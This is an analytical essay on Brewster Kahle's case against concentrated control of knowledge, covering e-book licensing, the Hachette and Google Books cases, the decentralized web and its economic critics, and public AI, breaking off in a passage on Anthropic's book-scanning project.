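# Brewster Kahle on the concentration of knowledge and the decentralized web

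## Kahle's case against a few companies controlling access to knowledge

Brewster Kahle is an American computer engineer and librarian who founded the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library in San Francisco, in 1996. He studied artificial intelligence at MIT, graduated in 1982, and helped launch Thinking Machines, a maker of parallel supercomputers. In 1989 he helped create WAIS (Wide Area Information Server), a pre-web system for publishing and searching documents over the internet. He later sold the company he built on it to AOL. He also co-founded Alexa Internet, which catalogued the web, and sold it to Amazon in 1999. On a September 2025 podcast by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that has also represented the Archive in court, Kahle traced all this to 1980, when a college friend asked him what future would be better because of his technology. He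 could think of only two answers, protecting people's privacy and building a library of everything. He could not make encryption chips cheaply enough for the people he wanted to help, so he went to work on the library, which aims to provide "universal access to all knowledge".

The Archive's best-known service is the Wayback Machine, which shows saved copies of web pages and reached its trillionth page in October 2025. Kahle built it because of what he regards as a flaw in the web's design. A web page normally sits on one machine, and when its owner changes or deletes it, the earlier version is gone. Print publishers, by contrast, sold copies that buyers often kept long after the publisher had closed. Kahle complains that books, journals, music and films are becoming like web pages, with one master copy that the publisher keeps, and that a few large companies control most of the master copies.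 His argument developed around libraries, but he has since extended it. In 2015 he proposed a decentralized web, in which many independent computers would store and serve each site, and he now also argues for "public AI", meaning AI that libraries, universities, nonprofits or governments run for the public.

### Renting instead of owning

A library that buys a printed book can lend it to as many people as it likes until the book wears out. Under an e-book licence, the library rents the book on the publisher's terms and never owns a copy. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit described these terms in *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive* (2024), in which it ruled against Kahle's Internet Archive. According to the court, publishers at first offered libraries perpetual e-book licences. HarperCollins stopped offering them to public libraries in 2011, Penguin Random House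 in 2018 and Hachette in 2019. HarperCollins now offers a licence that expires after 26 loans, and Hachette offers one that expires after two years. Penguin Random House charges libraries more for a licence than for the printed book. Of the four publishers in the case, only Wiley still offered public libraries perpetual licences.

Anyone can copy a digital file perfectly, and the Los Angeles Times' *Here's why you can't 'own' your ebooks* (2022) traces publishers' restrictions to a fear of unlimited piracy. Kahle thinks libraries have already had this problem with microfilm. In the interview published as Nieman Lab's *After 25 years, Brewster Kahle and the Internet Archive are still working*, he recalls Robert Binkley, a historian who in the 1930s wanted to use microfilm to bring scholarship to rural readers. The medium ended up largely with University Microfilms, a company that grew into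 the academic publisher ProQuest. Kahle says a library that wants to move such film to a newer medium must negotiate a new licence, which costs so much that a lot of material is not moved.

When libraries rent books, whoever holds the master file can alter or withdraw it in every library at once. In *Libraries at Risk*, a 2025 EDUCAUSE interview, Kahle says libraries are becoming a "Netflix of books", with titles that appear and disappear. He adds that libraries now send their readers to other companies' databases, where those companies can watch what people read.

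Kahle offers little evidence of how often publishers use this power. In *Vanishing Culture*, an essay on the library system, Kahle (2025) gives Netflix as an example, writing that its terms forbid archiving, so it can change or remove a film for all subscribers at once. But the clause he quotes comes from the terms of Netflix's online shop and covers content obtained through that shop. In *Brewster Kahle Is a Creative Force*, Mooney's (2026) interview for the Canadian magazine The Tyee, Kahle insists that publishers do change things and that the Archive knows because it records them, but he names no case. The power is still real, because a library that holds no copy has nothing to check the current version against.

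Kahle cares most about that last point. He told Mooney that people need to compare documents to think critically. A reader who cannot do so is "subject to whatever you were told". He believes that people under forty have learned mostly from screens, that Wikipedia is admirable but thin, and that the missing books help explain why people now argue over whether the Holocaust happened. This is a large causal claim, and he offers no study to support it. Readers also still have access to e-books. The Second Circuit noted that more than 93% of public libraries lend them, and that loans through OverDrive, the main commercial distributor in the case, rose dramatically between 2010 and 2020. But libraries have lost the permanence and independence that come from holding their own copies.

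### Antitrust, and who counts as a monopolist

Licensing lets a publisher control a book after a library has paid for it, but to explain why so few companies became dominant, Kahle turns to antitrust, the law that restrains monopolies. On the EFF podcast he called the relaxation of US antitrust law "the big thing I think I may have gotten wrong" when he started out in 1980. He had expected the internet to let small ideas become popular without a gatekeeper's permission, as the early web did for a while. Instead it let successful firms dominate worldwide, whereas earlier monopolies had mostly been confined to one country.

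Kahle describes the history as three wars. In the first, over network infrastructure, the internet beat AT&T, helped by the government's breakup of the company. In the second, open protocols beat AOL. The third is over content. The Archive was built for that war, and he told Nieman Lab that his side had made less progress there. He thinks even the victory for open software has been partly reversed. Older open-source licences required a company to share its improvements when it distributed the software. Facebook and Google run the software on their own servers and distribute only the results, so the requirement never applies.

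In his *Vanishing Culture* essay, Kahle names three causes of concentration: weak antitrust enforcement, which let publishers merge; internet technology, which let a successful online publisher become dominant everywhere; and an advertising model that leaves few commercial winners. Only the first is a failure of law enforcement. If the other two would have produced giants anyway, stricter enforcement would have had to continually counteract the economics of the medium, and Kahle does not say how much it could have achieved.

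In the EDUCAUSE interview, Kahle says the platforms include not only Facebook and Twitter, which people usually think of, but also OverDrive and Hoopla, which supply libraries with e-books and other media, and the journal platform ScienceDirect. Small publishers have to accept these platforms' rules or stay out. He makes the same criticism of nonprofits: HathiTrust, a digital library run by a consortium of research libraries; JSTOR, an archive of journals; and OCLC, which maintains the world's largest shared library catalogue. Libraries pay for all of them and then find it hard to leave. So Kahle objects to dependence on any single supplier, even a nonprofit.

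The two halves of this argument are hard to join because concentration and licensing are separate problems. Copyright gives every publisher exclusive rights in its own titles, so a hundred small publishers could each refuse to sell e-books outright. Breaking up the big publishers would not by itself let libraries own e-books. But competition might give libraries other publishers to buy from, and most of Kahle's remedies depend on that.

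### "A game with many winners"

Kahle wants what he calls "a game with many winners", an information economy with many authors, publishers, booksellers, libraries and toolmakers, none of them dominant. Some authors would earn a living from it, and others, such as academics, would simply find readers. Libraries would serve their own towns and lend to one another.

Kahle's most practical proposal is for US libraries to spend more of their budgets on publishers who will sell them an e-book file to keep. He says libraries account for over 5% of trade publishing revenue, and argues that more of their money would reach authors this way. In American Libraries' *Newsmaker* (2025), he says publishers prevent libraries from buying any e-books, but this is an overstatement, since his own plan relies on small publishers that do sell them. He concedes in the same interview that the plan is "a big ask".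 A library that moved its whole budget to independent presses would have to tell its readers that it no longer had the best-sellers, and libraries' share of revenue gives them only limited bargaining power over a large publisher.

He also wants libraries to run their own collections again, and he makes a good point about cost. The Archive has digitized about 8 million books and 5 million issues of periodicals. He told EDUCAUSE that the text, without page images, would fit on a thumb drive and that a $1,500 desktop computer could serve it. He also thinks libraries should keep copies of one another's holdings. He had recent reasons to say so, since a ransomware attack had hit the British Library, attackers had disabled Seattle's public library for months, and the Archive itself had gone offline. But a library that can store the text of eight million books on a thumb drive may still lack permission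 to lend most of them.

Kahle asks for legislation that gives libraries at least the same rights over digital works that they have over physical ones, and he objects to long copyright terms. Under a treaty that the United States pressed for, Canada extended its term from fifty years after an author's death to seventy, so almost nothing new will enter the public domain there for twenty years. Kahle told Mooney that he sees "no public benefit" in the change, only a corporate one.

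### Google Books

Book scanning was the first large test of these ideas. In 2004 Google announced that it would digitize the holdings of major research libraries, including those of Harvard, Oxford and the University of Michigan. The Internet Archive, which was also starting to scan books, formed the Open Content Alliance with many university libraries and, for a short time, Microsoft. The alliance set out to build an open collection alongside Google's closed one. It gradually ended, and the Archive continued scanning alone.

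In 2008, Google and the authors and publishers who had sued it in 2005 proposed a settlement. Google would pay $125 million, share future revenue, and sell access to out-of-print books unless the author opted out. In *A Book Grab by Google*, a Washington Post opinion piece, Kahle (2009) asked the court to reject the settlement. A class action binds everyone in the class, including people who never come forward, and this class included the owners of "orphan" books, whose rights holders nobody can find. Kahle argued that Google would therefore receive a permanent licence to sell books that no rival could license, because a rival would have no one to negotiate with. A new Book Rights Registry would set prices together with Google. Kahle counted this as two monopolies created by a court, and pointed out that courts had restrained monopolies in earlier cases, such as those of IBM, AT&T and Microsoft.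 He estimated that a public alternative with ten million books would cost as much as sixty miles of highway.

The judge rejected the settlement because it would have given Google a near monopoly over orphan works, an objection close to Kahle's. Google later won the underlying case because the courts held that searching scanned books and showing short snippets was fair use, the US rule that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission.

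This was a poor result for readers, and a librarian argues in the magazine Asterisk that the rejected deal would have served them better. Of the first seven million library books that Google scanned, about one million were in the public domain and another million were in print. The other five million were under copyright and out of print, and almost all of them remain closed to readers. The settlement would have opened most of these. Congress could have done the same without handing the books to one company, but it has not acted. I think Kahle was right about the monopoly, but avoiding it has kept most of these books closed for two decades.

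To avoid that trade, the essay proposes that a trusted body license out-of-print books collectively and let any author opt out. The US Copyright Office recommended a pilot of such a scheme in 2015, and the European Union adopted one in 2019.

### The publishers' suit

The Archive also lent books still under copyright through controlled digital lending, in which a library lends scans of a book it owns in print, to one reader at a time for each copy owned. In 2011 the Archive began the service at issue in the suit. A partner nonprofit bought used books or took donations, the Archive scanned them, and the paper copies went into shipping containers so that nobody else could borrow them. A reader could borrow up to ten scans for fourteen days each, with software to prevent copying. From 2018, if a partner library held a non-circulating copy of a title, the Archive let one more reader borrow the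 scan. By the later stages of the suit, the collection held over 3.2 million copyrighted books, and readers borrowed about 70,000 a day.

In March 2020, after the pandemic closed schools and libraries, the Archive dropped the one-to-one limit and let up to 10,000 people borrow the same scan at once. It called this the National Emergency Library. Hachette, HarperCollins, Wiley and Penguin Random House sued on June 1 over 127 books, and the Archive restored its limits two weeks later. In their complaint, the publishers also called controlled digital lending itself an "invented" theory with no basis in law, according to Publishers Weekly's *Internet Archive to End National Emergency Library Initiative*. Kahle answered that many libraries had lent this way for nine years, using the same digital protections that publishers use.

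The publishers won in the district court in 2023 and again on appeal in September 2024. The Second Circuit rejected one of their arguments, holding that the Archive's lending was not commercial. But the scans served the same purpose as the originals and gave readers the whole book, unlike the search tools of Google and HathiTrust. The Archive had advertised to libraries with the line "You Don't Have to Buy it Again!"

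Neither side measured harm to the market well. An economist for the Archive, Rasmus Jørgensen, reasoned that if its scans replaced licensed e-books, OverDrive loans of the same titles should have risen once the emergency library closed, but they fell. The publishers' expert replied that the pandemic surge in e-reading was fading at the same moment, which is a fair objection to a comparison of two points in time. A second economist, Imke Reimers, found no statistically significant harm to the books' sales rankings on Amazon, but rankings of print editions are a poor measure of e-book revenue. The publishers produced no data of their own. The court held that they did not need any, because the party claiming fair use must prove the absence of harm, and it found it "self-evident" that free copies would displace paid ones if the practice spread. The ruling therefore does not show that the Archive's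 lending reduced sales.

The ruling challenges Kahle's central argument. The judges accepted that library licences often cost more than print and last for less time. They also noted that the Archive had tried to buy perpetual e-books from the publishers, who refused, but they gave this no weight because a failed negotiation does not confer a right to copy. They called exclusive control "a feature, not a bug" of copyright because it gives authors a financial incentive to write. The novelist Sandra Cisneros told the court that finding her books on the Archive's site was like seeing her stolen possessions in a pawn shop. Kahle tends to speak of conglomerates, but his argument has the most difficulty accounting for authors like Cisneros, who live on royalties.

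In *Statement from Brewster Kahle*, Kahle (2023) described the appeal as a fight for the core mission of libraries, preservation and access. He later told Mooney that the publishers sued partly because the Archive had linked Wikipedia citations to scanned pages, but the court described their case as one about lost licence fees. The American Library Association and the Association of Research Libraries, represented by the lawyer Brandon Butler, filed a brief in support of neither party. After the ruling, The Scholarly Kitchen (2024), a blog on academic publishing, asked how libraries had come to rely so fully on a legal theory that failed so easily.

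The Archive did not appeal to the Supreme Court. It has removed over 500,000 books from lending, and it still takes down titles when member companies of the publishers' association ask. The injunction covers only books that publishers also offer as e-books. Library Futures, an advocacy group that works with the Archive, argues in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* that lending scans of other books remains an open legal question. Libraries may therefore be able to lend scans of many of the out-of-print books that Google Books failed to make available, though the court's reasoning offers little reassurance to a cautious library.

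In a second suit, record labels sought nearly $700 million over the Great 78 Project, which digitizes 78 rpm records from about 1898 to the 1950s. Kahle told American Libraries that damages in the hundreds of millions would end the Archive. The parties later settled, but the threat had shown that much of the web's history depended on one nonprofit under one country's law, which was awkward for a critic of concentration. Kahle has long tried to spread that risk through separate sister libraries, in Europe since 2004 and in Canada since 2006, which are meant to hold copies of one another's collections.

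## The decentralized web as a remedy, and the economic objection to it

Kahle proposed a technical answer to this kind of dependence before the lawsuits. In *Locking the Web Open, a Call for a Decentralized Web*, he asked a gathering of foundations in February 2015 to fund the decentralized web. He published a longer version as an essay that August.

The internet, the network underneath the web, can lose any one part and keep working. Kahle pointed out that a website can't do this because its address points to a single server. He said the average page lasts about 100 days before it changes or disappears. A government can block the server, as China blocks the Archive and the New York Times, and anyone watching it can record who reads what. Kahle's example was American and British intelligence agencies targeting WikiLeaks readers. He thought the web was fun and wanted a version that was also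 reliable and private.

Kahle drew his remedy from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, whose phrase "code is law" means that software design governs what people can do online much as legislation does. A statute can forbid a company to track its readers only within one country, but a protocol, the shared rules computers use to exchange data, can make tracking harder everywhere. Kahle concluded that free expression, privacy and access to knowledge had to be built into the web's protocols, and he hoped this would make openness "irrevocable".

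### How a peer-to-peer website works

Kahle's model was Amazon's cloud, which copies data across many machines, moves it closer to users and makes more copies of whatever is popular. He wanted the whole internet to work like that, on computers belonging to readers, libraries and anyone else who joined. The next year, the plan was reviewed by David Rosenthal, an engineer who co-founded a Stanford system that libraries use to keep copies of journals. *Brewster Kahle's "Distributed Web" proposal* (Rosenthal, 2016) lists the plan's requirements as peer-to-peer storage and serving, privacy, identity without a central login, versioning and easy payments. Kahle thought the parts already existed. JavaScript could run the software inside an ordinary browser, encryption could handle identity, and a blockchain, the kind of shared ledger behind Bitcoin, could serve as a database with no central owner.

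Suppose a hiking club publishes its routes this way, using a system like IPFS, one of the early attempts Rosenthal mentions. The secretary writes a page on her laptop. Her software runs the file through a hash function, which produces a short string of characters that would be different if she changed a single letter. That string becomes the page's address, so any computer with a copy can answer a request for the page. The software also creates two linked keys. The secretary signs a list of the site's current pages with the private key, which she keeps secret. Anyone can check her signature with the public key, which is also the site's permanent address. An entry in a shared ledger can link that address to a name people can remember.

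A member in another town can open the site even while the secretary's laptop is switched off. A program in his browser looks up the name, finds the public key and fetches the latest signed list. It then consults a directory, itself spread over many computers, to find out who holds the pages, perhaps two other members and a library. The browser takes pieces from each of them, recomputes the hashes and rejects anything that doesn't match, so the member doesn't have to trust the people who supplied the pages. His computer now has a copy too and can serve it to the next reader.

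If she corrects a route, the new page gets a new hash, and she signs a new list that links back to the old one. A library that stores every version of the site preserves its history, as Kahle wanted. Members sign their comments with their own keys instead of logging in through Facebook or Google. Readers could also pay the club directly, which would give publishers income that does not depend on advertising and surveillance.

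The design makes copying easy, but it doesn't oblige anyone to keep a copy. A page that few people read survives only as long as the secretary or a library keeps storing it. Publishing is also irrevocable, so if she posts a member's home address by mistake, she cannot recall the copies. If she loses her private key, no company can reset it for her.

Rosenthal agreed with Kahle's diagnosis and requirements but saw technical risks. Running strangers' programs in a browser invites attacks. Anonymity is hard to add to a network that connects one endpoint to another, and people had already unmasked users of Bitcoin and the anonymity network Tor. In the club's case, no central site can watch the member, but the computers that send him pages may see his network address. Rosenthal also worried that an early version might work just well enough to stay in use. In the late 1970s, engineers at Xerox's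 research centre in Palo Alto built an "Interim" File Server to use until a better system was ready, but it worked well enough that they never had a strong reason to replace it.

### From summit to camp

The Archive convened the first Decentralized Web Summit in San Francisco in June 2016. Kahle, the writer Cory Doctorow and Vint Cerf, a designer of the internet's basic protocols, gave keynotes. A second summit followed in 2018. Kahle then wanted something less like a conference. He had first attended the Chaos Communication Camp, a German hacker gathering, in 2003. DWeb Camp (2026) credits him with the idea of combining that camp's politics with the creative energy of the Burning Man festival. The first DWeb Camp took place in 2019 on an abandoned mushroom farm south of San Francisco, and others followed in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

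The Archive founded DWeb and still helps present the camps, but DWeb describes itself as an independent project, with self-governed local groups in cities from Vancouver to Shanghai. Supporters can endorse its principles, which include human agency, mutual respect and ecological awareness. These principles differ from what Kahle proposed in 2015 because they are commitments between people that no software enforces.

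He returned to the technical programme at a planning meeting in Berlin in February 2026. Internet Archive's *How DWeb Camp is Being Built in Berlin* describes a fireside chat in which Kahle discussed public AI, his successes and failures, and why decentralization mattered politically. According to the summary accompanying a recorded talk at the same venue, Kahle (2026) called archiving web pages a "kludge", a stopgap for a badly designed web. He proposed websites that anyone could "fork", or copy and develop separately, as programmers do with code on GitHub. He also urged his audience to use AI tools to build new web software without depending on venture capital.

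The camp ran from July 8 to 12 in a forest southwest of Berlin. DWeb (2026) counted over 370 campers and over 350 sessions and activities, though the Archive had earlier written of more than 700 campers. AI had its own venue, the AI Barn. DWeb Camp's *Breaking Up with Big Tech* (2026) offered a panel and practical help for people wanting to run AI assistants on their own machines. Another DWeb Camp workshop (2026) covered building models for languages that large firms neglect, from collecting data to offline use in rural communities. The Archive brought a project, described in DWeb Camp's *Ask Me Twice* (2026), that puts questions to many chatbots on a schedule and saves their answers in the Wayback Machine, so that researchers can later check what a chatbot told people and when.

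### Rosenthal's economic objection

Rosenthal went to the 2016 summit and came away frustrated. In *It Isn't About The Technology*, Rosenthal (2018) argues that Facebook, Google, Amazon and a few others dominate the web for economic reasons. They came to dominate it even though its underlying technology was already decentralized, and new decentralized protocols would face the same economic pressures.

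Rosenthal's main example is Diaspora, an open-source social network that launched in 2011. Six years later it had just under 60,000 active users, while Facebook had 1.37 billion a day. Diaspora had security flaws and trouble among its founders, but he thinks it would have stayed small even if it had been as good as Facebook. People use Facebook because their friends do, and nobody knew how to persuade groups of friends to leave together.

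Rosenthal expects that if Diaspora had been much better and users had started to move to it, Facebook would have both bought the team, drawing on its nearly $40 billion in cash and short-term investments, and assigned some of its own engineers to copy the improvements. Copying would have been cheap, because Facebook already had a working system and did not have to bear the extra cost of decentralization.

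Open standards don't solve this either. Under Solid, a project led by the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, people keep their data in personal "pods" and let applications read it from there. Rosenthal asks why Facebook would agree to that, when its value rests on exclusive control of personal data. Even if researchers adopted pods, he expects the publisher Elsevier would end up hosting them, because universities are eager to outsource their computing. Open access, the movement to make research papers free to read, is a precedent that bears directly on Kahle's quarrel with publishers. Its supporters hoped to bypass the big academic publishers, but the publishers adapted, and Elsevier now profits from open access.

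In his keynote, Doctorow said that the people who built the early web had let it centralize through small compromises, each of which seemed reasonable at the time. He advised the new builders to bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast, through measures such as software licences that nobody can revoke. Such measures might help a project like Diaspora, whose founders came under pressure from investors to find a more profitable business. But they would protect a decentralized network only after people had joined it, and Rosenthal asks why people would join.

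Rosenthal's answer is antitrust. He writes that if a decentralized web ever wins mass adoption, someone will have worked out how to use antitrust law to make room for it, and someone else will have designed technology to fit. Kahle also blames weak antitrust enforcement, so the two disagree less than they seem to. Announcing a camp talk, Kahle (2023) described decentralization as a way to "bend technology away from monopoly" and said that removing central points of control had never been the whole aim. They still disagree about order, because Kahle's movement builds the tools and hopes the economics will follow, whereas Rosenthal wants a plan for the economics first.

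For social networks, Rosenthal has the better argument. Kahle hopes AI coding tools will help, but the cost of writing software was never the main obstacle, and Facebook can use the same tools. Rosenthal's argument is weaker for publishing and preservation, because a reader of the hiking club's site needs only one computer that still holds the page, while a Facebook user needs friends on the same network. When a commenter on the 2018 post suggested that decentralized tools could be useful alongside Facebook, in fields such as law or medicine, Rosenthal replied that this would not decentralize the web. He was right, but such tools could still keep many pages from disappearing.

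Politics may also change what people will pay for. In *Local-first in an unstable world*, Kleppmann (2026) argues that international tension is making local-first software a strategic necessity. Such software keeps the main copy of a person's data on their own device. A government that fears losing access to a foreign supplier may accept higher costs and less convenience. Rosenthal's account is mostly about consumers and hardly accounts for such a buyer. But a ministry that runs its own chat service does not reduce Google's power over everyone else.

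### What people have adopted

The most successful systems from this community are not fully peer-to-peer. Matrix, a chat protocol begun in 2014, is federated, meaning that independent organizations run servers that exchange messages. Open-source communities and government bodies use it. Its developers have explored a peer-to-peer version for years and reported recent progress at the 2026 camp.

Bluesky, a social network with tens of millions of accounts, runs on an open protocol meant to let users change providers without losing their contacts. Its chief technology officer, Paul Frazee, helped design that protocol, and he credits much of his career to people he met at the summits and camps, according to DWeb Camp's panel announcement (2026). Bluesky is far larger than Diaspora ever was, so an open social network can grow. But it grew as a venture-funded company that runs most of the service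 itself, and its users' ability to switch providers has not been seriously tested.

DWeb Camp's *Unbundling Decentralization* (2026) offers a sensible way to judge such cases. It argues that "decentralization" lumps together several aims, such as privacy, resistance to censorship and a credible way to leave a provider, and that builders should pursue these directly instead of insisting on one network design. Bluesky, for example, may offer readers a way to leave a provider but not much more privacy.

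Kahle's 2015 design, in which readers serve websites to one another from ordinary browsers, has not caught on. According to Internet Archive's *DWeb in 2025* (2025), DWeb's own sites became available through IPFS only that year, and visitors need a special browser or an extension to reach them that way. The organizers also admitted that they still used Discord, a chat service owned by one company, because most people found it easier. They have since linked Discord to Matrix, and they ran the 2026 camp's ticketing and scheduling on open-source software.

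People who cannot rely on central services have stronger reasons to switch to decentralized ones. Internet Archive's *Introducing Department of Decentralization, DWeb Camp 2026 partner* (2026) includes an account by Pumsuanhang Suantak, whose group set out to bring Wi-Fi to a valley in Myanmar. After the 2021 coup, the army cut fibre lines and mobile towers, and the group turned to radio networks that work without outside connections. Another participant, Esther, described a community network in Seattle that serves hundreds of users. Such projects matter greatly to their users, but they are small, and most have no steady income. Raul, one of the camp's Berlin partners, called the lack of stable funding the open-source movement's most pressing challenge. Kahle had listed easy payments among his requirements, but that part of the plan remains largely unfinished.

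### Spreading the Archive itself

In a comment under his 2018 post, Rosenthal borrows a distinction from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, between how many computers a system runs on and how many people and organizations control them. Amazon's cloud, which Kahle took as a model in 2015, runs on a vast number of machines but has one owner. The Archive has a similar problem. Edwards (2026), who manages its infrastructure, reports that it has over 210 petabytes of unique data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and 22,000 disks in datacentres around San Francisco Bay.

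In October 2024 attackers stole data on about 31 million of the Archive's user accounts and flooded its site with traffic. Kahle told EDUCAUSE that the Archive stopped collecting web pages for three days, that the Wayback Machine was down for five, and that some other services took about a week to return. In an interview carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2024), he said that the attackers had demanded no ransom and that the Archive was adding better firewalls and cleaning up its code. In July 2024, a power failure at one datacentre had also taken the Wayback Machine offline, Data Center Dynamics reported. People who needed old web pages during these outages had no second Wayback Machine to use.

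Kahle's remedy for this is the sister libraries abroad. He told The Tyee that the Canadian one holds material from about 300 Canadian institutions. In 2024 it opened a full datacentre in Vancouver that mirrors content from California, and Edwards says the Archive is adding sites in the European Union and the Caribbean in 2026. A Swiss foundation joined in May 2026. Internet Archive (2026) says the foundation will be based in St. Gallen and operate independently, preserve endangered archives from around the world, and work with the local university to archive AI models. Internet Archive Switzerland's *Endangered Archives* (2026) rejects "dark archives", collections that an institution preserves but nobody can read.

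These libraries guard against different dangers. A mirror in Vancouver protects the data from an earthquake in California, but it keeps the service running only if it can also answer readers' requests. A separate foundation offers some protection from an American court or government. But if all the sites run the same software, one security flaw could expose every copy.

Full copies are also expensive. The Archive takes in about 123 terabytes (123,000 gigabytes) a day, so each complete mirror must grow by about 45,000 terabytes a year. 404 Media's *The AI Hard Drive Shortage Is Making It More Expensive and Harder* reports that the Archive and other preservation groups are struggling to find affordable disks. Many libraries could store the text of the books, though few could store the whole collection.

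### Does the text fit on a thumb drive?

Simple arithmetic can test Kahle's claims about storing the Archive's text on a thumb drive and serving it from a $1,500 computer. In an interview with ACM Queue (2018), he put the plain text of a book at about one megabyte. This is a high estimate, since an 80,000-word book takes up roughly half a megabyte, so the table below uses both figures. It also assumes that a periodical issue takes up 0.3 megabytes (about 50,000 words) and that text compresses to a quarter of its original size, which good software can achieve with English.

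| | 1 MB per book | 0.5 MB per book |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million books | 8 TB | 4 TB |
| 5 million periodical issues | 1.5 TB | 1.5 TB |
| Total | 9.5 TB | 5.5 TB |
| Total after compression | 2.4 TB | 1.4 TB |

Large thumb drives hold about two terabytes, so the claim is true with compression and the smaller estimate, but narrowly false with Kahle's own figure. A search index would need more space, which a second drive would provide.

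The claim about the computer is easier to support. Kahle speaks of a community of up to tens of thousands of people. If 20,000 readers each opened five one-megabyte books a day, the computer would send out 100 gigabytes a day, an average of about 9 megabits per second. A good office connection could carry even ten times that rate in busy hours. A library would still want a spare computer and someone to maintain the system, and its readers would do without the illustrations and page images.

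## How Kahle and others apply the argument to large AI firms

A small library may be able to store the text of eight million books, but its readers would struggle to find anything in them. Kahle expects AI to help. On the EFF podcast, he credited machine learning with making Google's results relevant where keyword searches had failed, and he called the newer language models behind chatbots "absolutely fantastic". He told Mooney in April 2026 that he was "all for AI tools and technologies", as long as policy prevented an outcome with "just a few gigantic winners".

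In the same interview, Kahle criticized industrial policies that favour large technology companies and said that publishing conglomerates were behind a lot of the problems. AI firms are not his main target. He feared that nobody in Canada would act and that Canadians would come to depend on "American or Chinese megaliths". He would rather see 300 Canadian organizations use AI on their own collections. He had sounded gloomier in November 2025, when he told the technology site Ars Technica that AI's momentum risked giving corporations more control over information. In September 2026 he discussed the future of libraries with Stephen Wyber of the International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA) in Future Knowledge's *The Internet Archive at 30*. According to its notes, Kahle explored how libraries could use AI without giving up their role as stewards of knowledge.

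### What public AI would do

Kahle uses the term "public AI" loosely. On the EFF podcast he asked that it be "respectful", and he said that Internet Archive Europe, one of the sister libraries, was working on "values driven AI technology". The clearest definition came from Cindy Cohn, EFF's executive director and one of his hosts, who took him to mean AI that no single company controls and that gives the public both information and the tools to "build the next thing". Kahle agreed and turned to antitrust. Cohn's definition does not cover who would pay for the computing.

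Kahle gives the example of agricultural records from across the twentieth century, which the Archive is digitizing. Climate change has made them useful again, because pests that once lived only in Mexico have reached Louisiana and Texas. He doubts that anyone will find the right old newsletter with a keyword search. He gave Mooney similar examples from Canadian collections, including river surveys and decades of fish studies.

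Suppose a Texas farmer finds an unfamiliar beetle on his cotton. A library has scanned old farm bulletins, converted the scans to text and split the text into short passages. A model has turned each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the farmer describes the beetle, the model converts his question in the same way, and the software retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest. The search may find a bulletin from the 1950s even if its writer used a different name for the beetle. A language model then writes an answer from those passages and links to the scanned pages. The farmer needs the links to check the answer, because language models make mistakes.

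A library can do all this without training a model. It can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can run, and use it on its own computers. The maker can't delete that copy, so the library holds it much as it holds a printed book. But the library still depends on someone else to train the next model, and a company that releases its models today may stop doing so.

Kahle has also made a more ambitious proposal, for a public AI research lab. He presented it in July 2023 at a workshop that the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, held at the Archive. *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* (Duettmann, Peterson and Miller, 2023) summarizes the plan. The lab would bring AI researchers together with research libraries and their data, and climate research would be an early use. Participating organizations would contribute government documents,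 public web pages and "gray literature" (reports not issued by commercial publishers), and would take care to preserve the metadata, which records what each item is and where it came from. The lab would also need climate researchers, people to use its results, and a supply of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Other speakers at the workshop discussed the dangers of superintelligence, but neither the summary of Kahle's talk nor his interviews with EFF and Mooney include his views on AI safety or catastrophic risk.

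Some of the lab's data could come from Democracy's Library, an Archive project that gathers what national, regional and local governments publish. Kahle told EFF that democracies publish openly, but that most of this material is either unavailable or in expensive databases. The project offers it in bulk so that others can build services on it. He said Internet Archive Canada and its university partners had already digitized all of the Canadian federal government's print publications. A library takes less legal risk with such documents than with novels or textbooks. The Archive also records television from around the world and now produces English summaries that help viewers elsewhere follow what Russian state television broadcasts to Russians.

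Money is a harder problem than data. Kahle told Mooney that the Archive's US operation aims to raise about $30 million a year, which would not pay for training a leading model. He trusts nonprofits to run public infrastructure because, he says, their legal form removes the incentive to sell out. OpenAI is a counterexample, since it began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money for computing.

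### Who can afford the legal risk

River surveys are a small part of AI training data. The leading firms also want books, most of which are under copyright. Several people besides Kahle argue that the struggle over books will leave a few firms in control.

Brandon Butler, the lawyer who represented the library associations in the Hachette appeal, says large firms can afford lawsuits and statutory damages that deter libraries. Under US law, a court can award statutory damages for each infringed work without proof of harm, normally at least $750 and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A library that copied a million books and lost in court could owe $750 million at the normal minimum, which is 25 years of the Archive's US budget. Kahle similarly told Ars Technica that probably only the biggest firms could outlast the copyright suits.

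Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has already survived a copyright lawsuit. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued it over their books, and the judge found that it had infringed copyright by keeping some seven million pirated copies in a central library. Anthropic settled in August 2025 for $1.5 billion, which equals fifty years of the Internet Archive's budget. In Tom's Guide's *Millions of books are reportedly being slaughtered to train AI*, the company says that it never commercially released a model trained on the two pirated collections at issue.

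The same judge held that training AI on lawfully bought books was fair use. He also approved Anthropic's scanning of printed books it had bought, because "the purchased print copy was destroyed and its digital replacement not redistributed". The Internet Archive, which had kept its printed books and lent out the scans, lost its case. The difference has a legal basis, because a scan that no outsider can read is less likely to replace a sale. But together the rulings make it safer to build a private collection than a shared one, an outcome Kahle has spent his career opposing.

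The *Bartz* ruling may also help smaller developers. A university that bought and scanned books could defend its training on the same grounds, but the ruling comes from one district court, so a cautious university might not rely on it.

### Buying books and destroying them

The lawsuit also revealed how Anthropic obtained its printed books, an effort the company called Project Panama. In an internal planning document, the company described the project as "our effort to destructively scan all the books in the world" and said it did not want the work to become known.

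According to Euronews' *Project Panama* (2026), the project began in early 2024, when Anthropic executives wanted books that would teach Claude "how to write well" instead of imitating "low quality internet speak". The company bought tens of thousands of books at a time from sellers such as Better World Books and the British company World of Books. A contractor cut off the spines with a hydraulic machine so the pages could go through a high-speed scanner, then discarded the paper.

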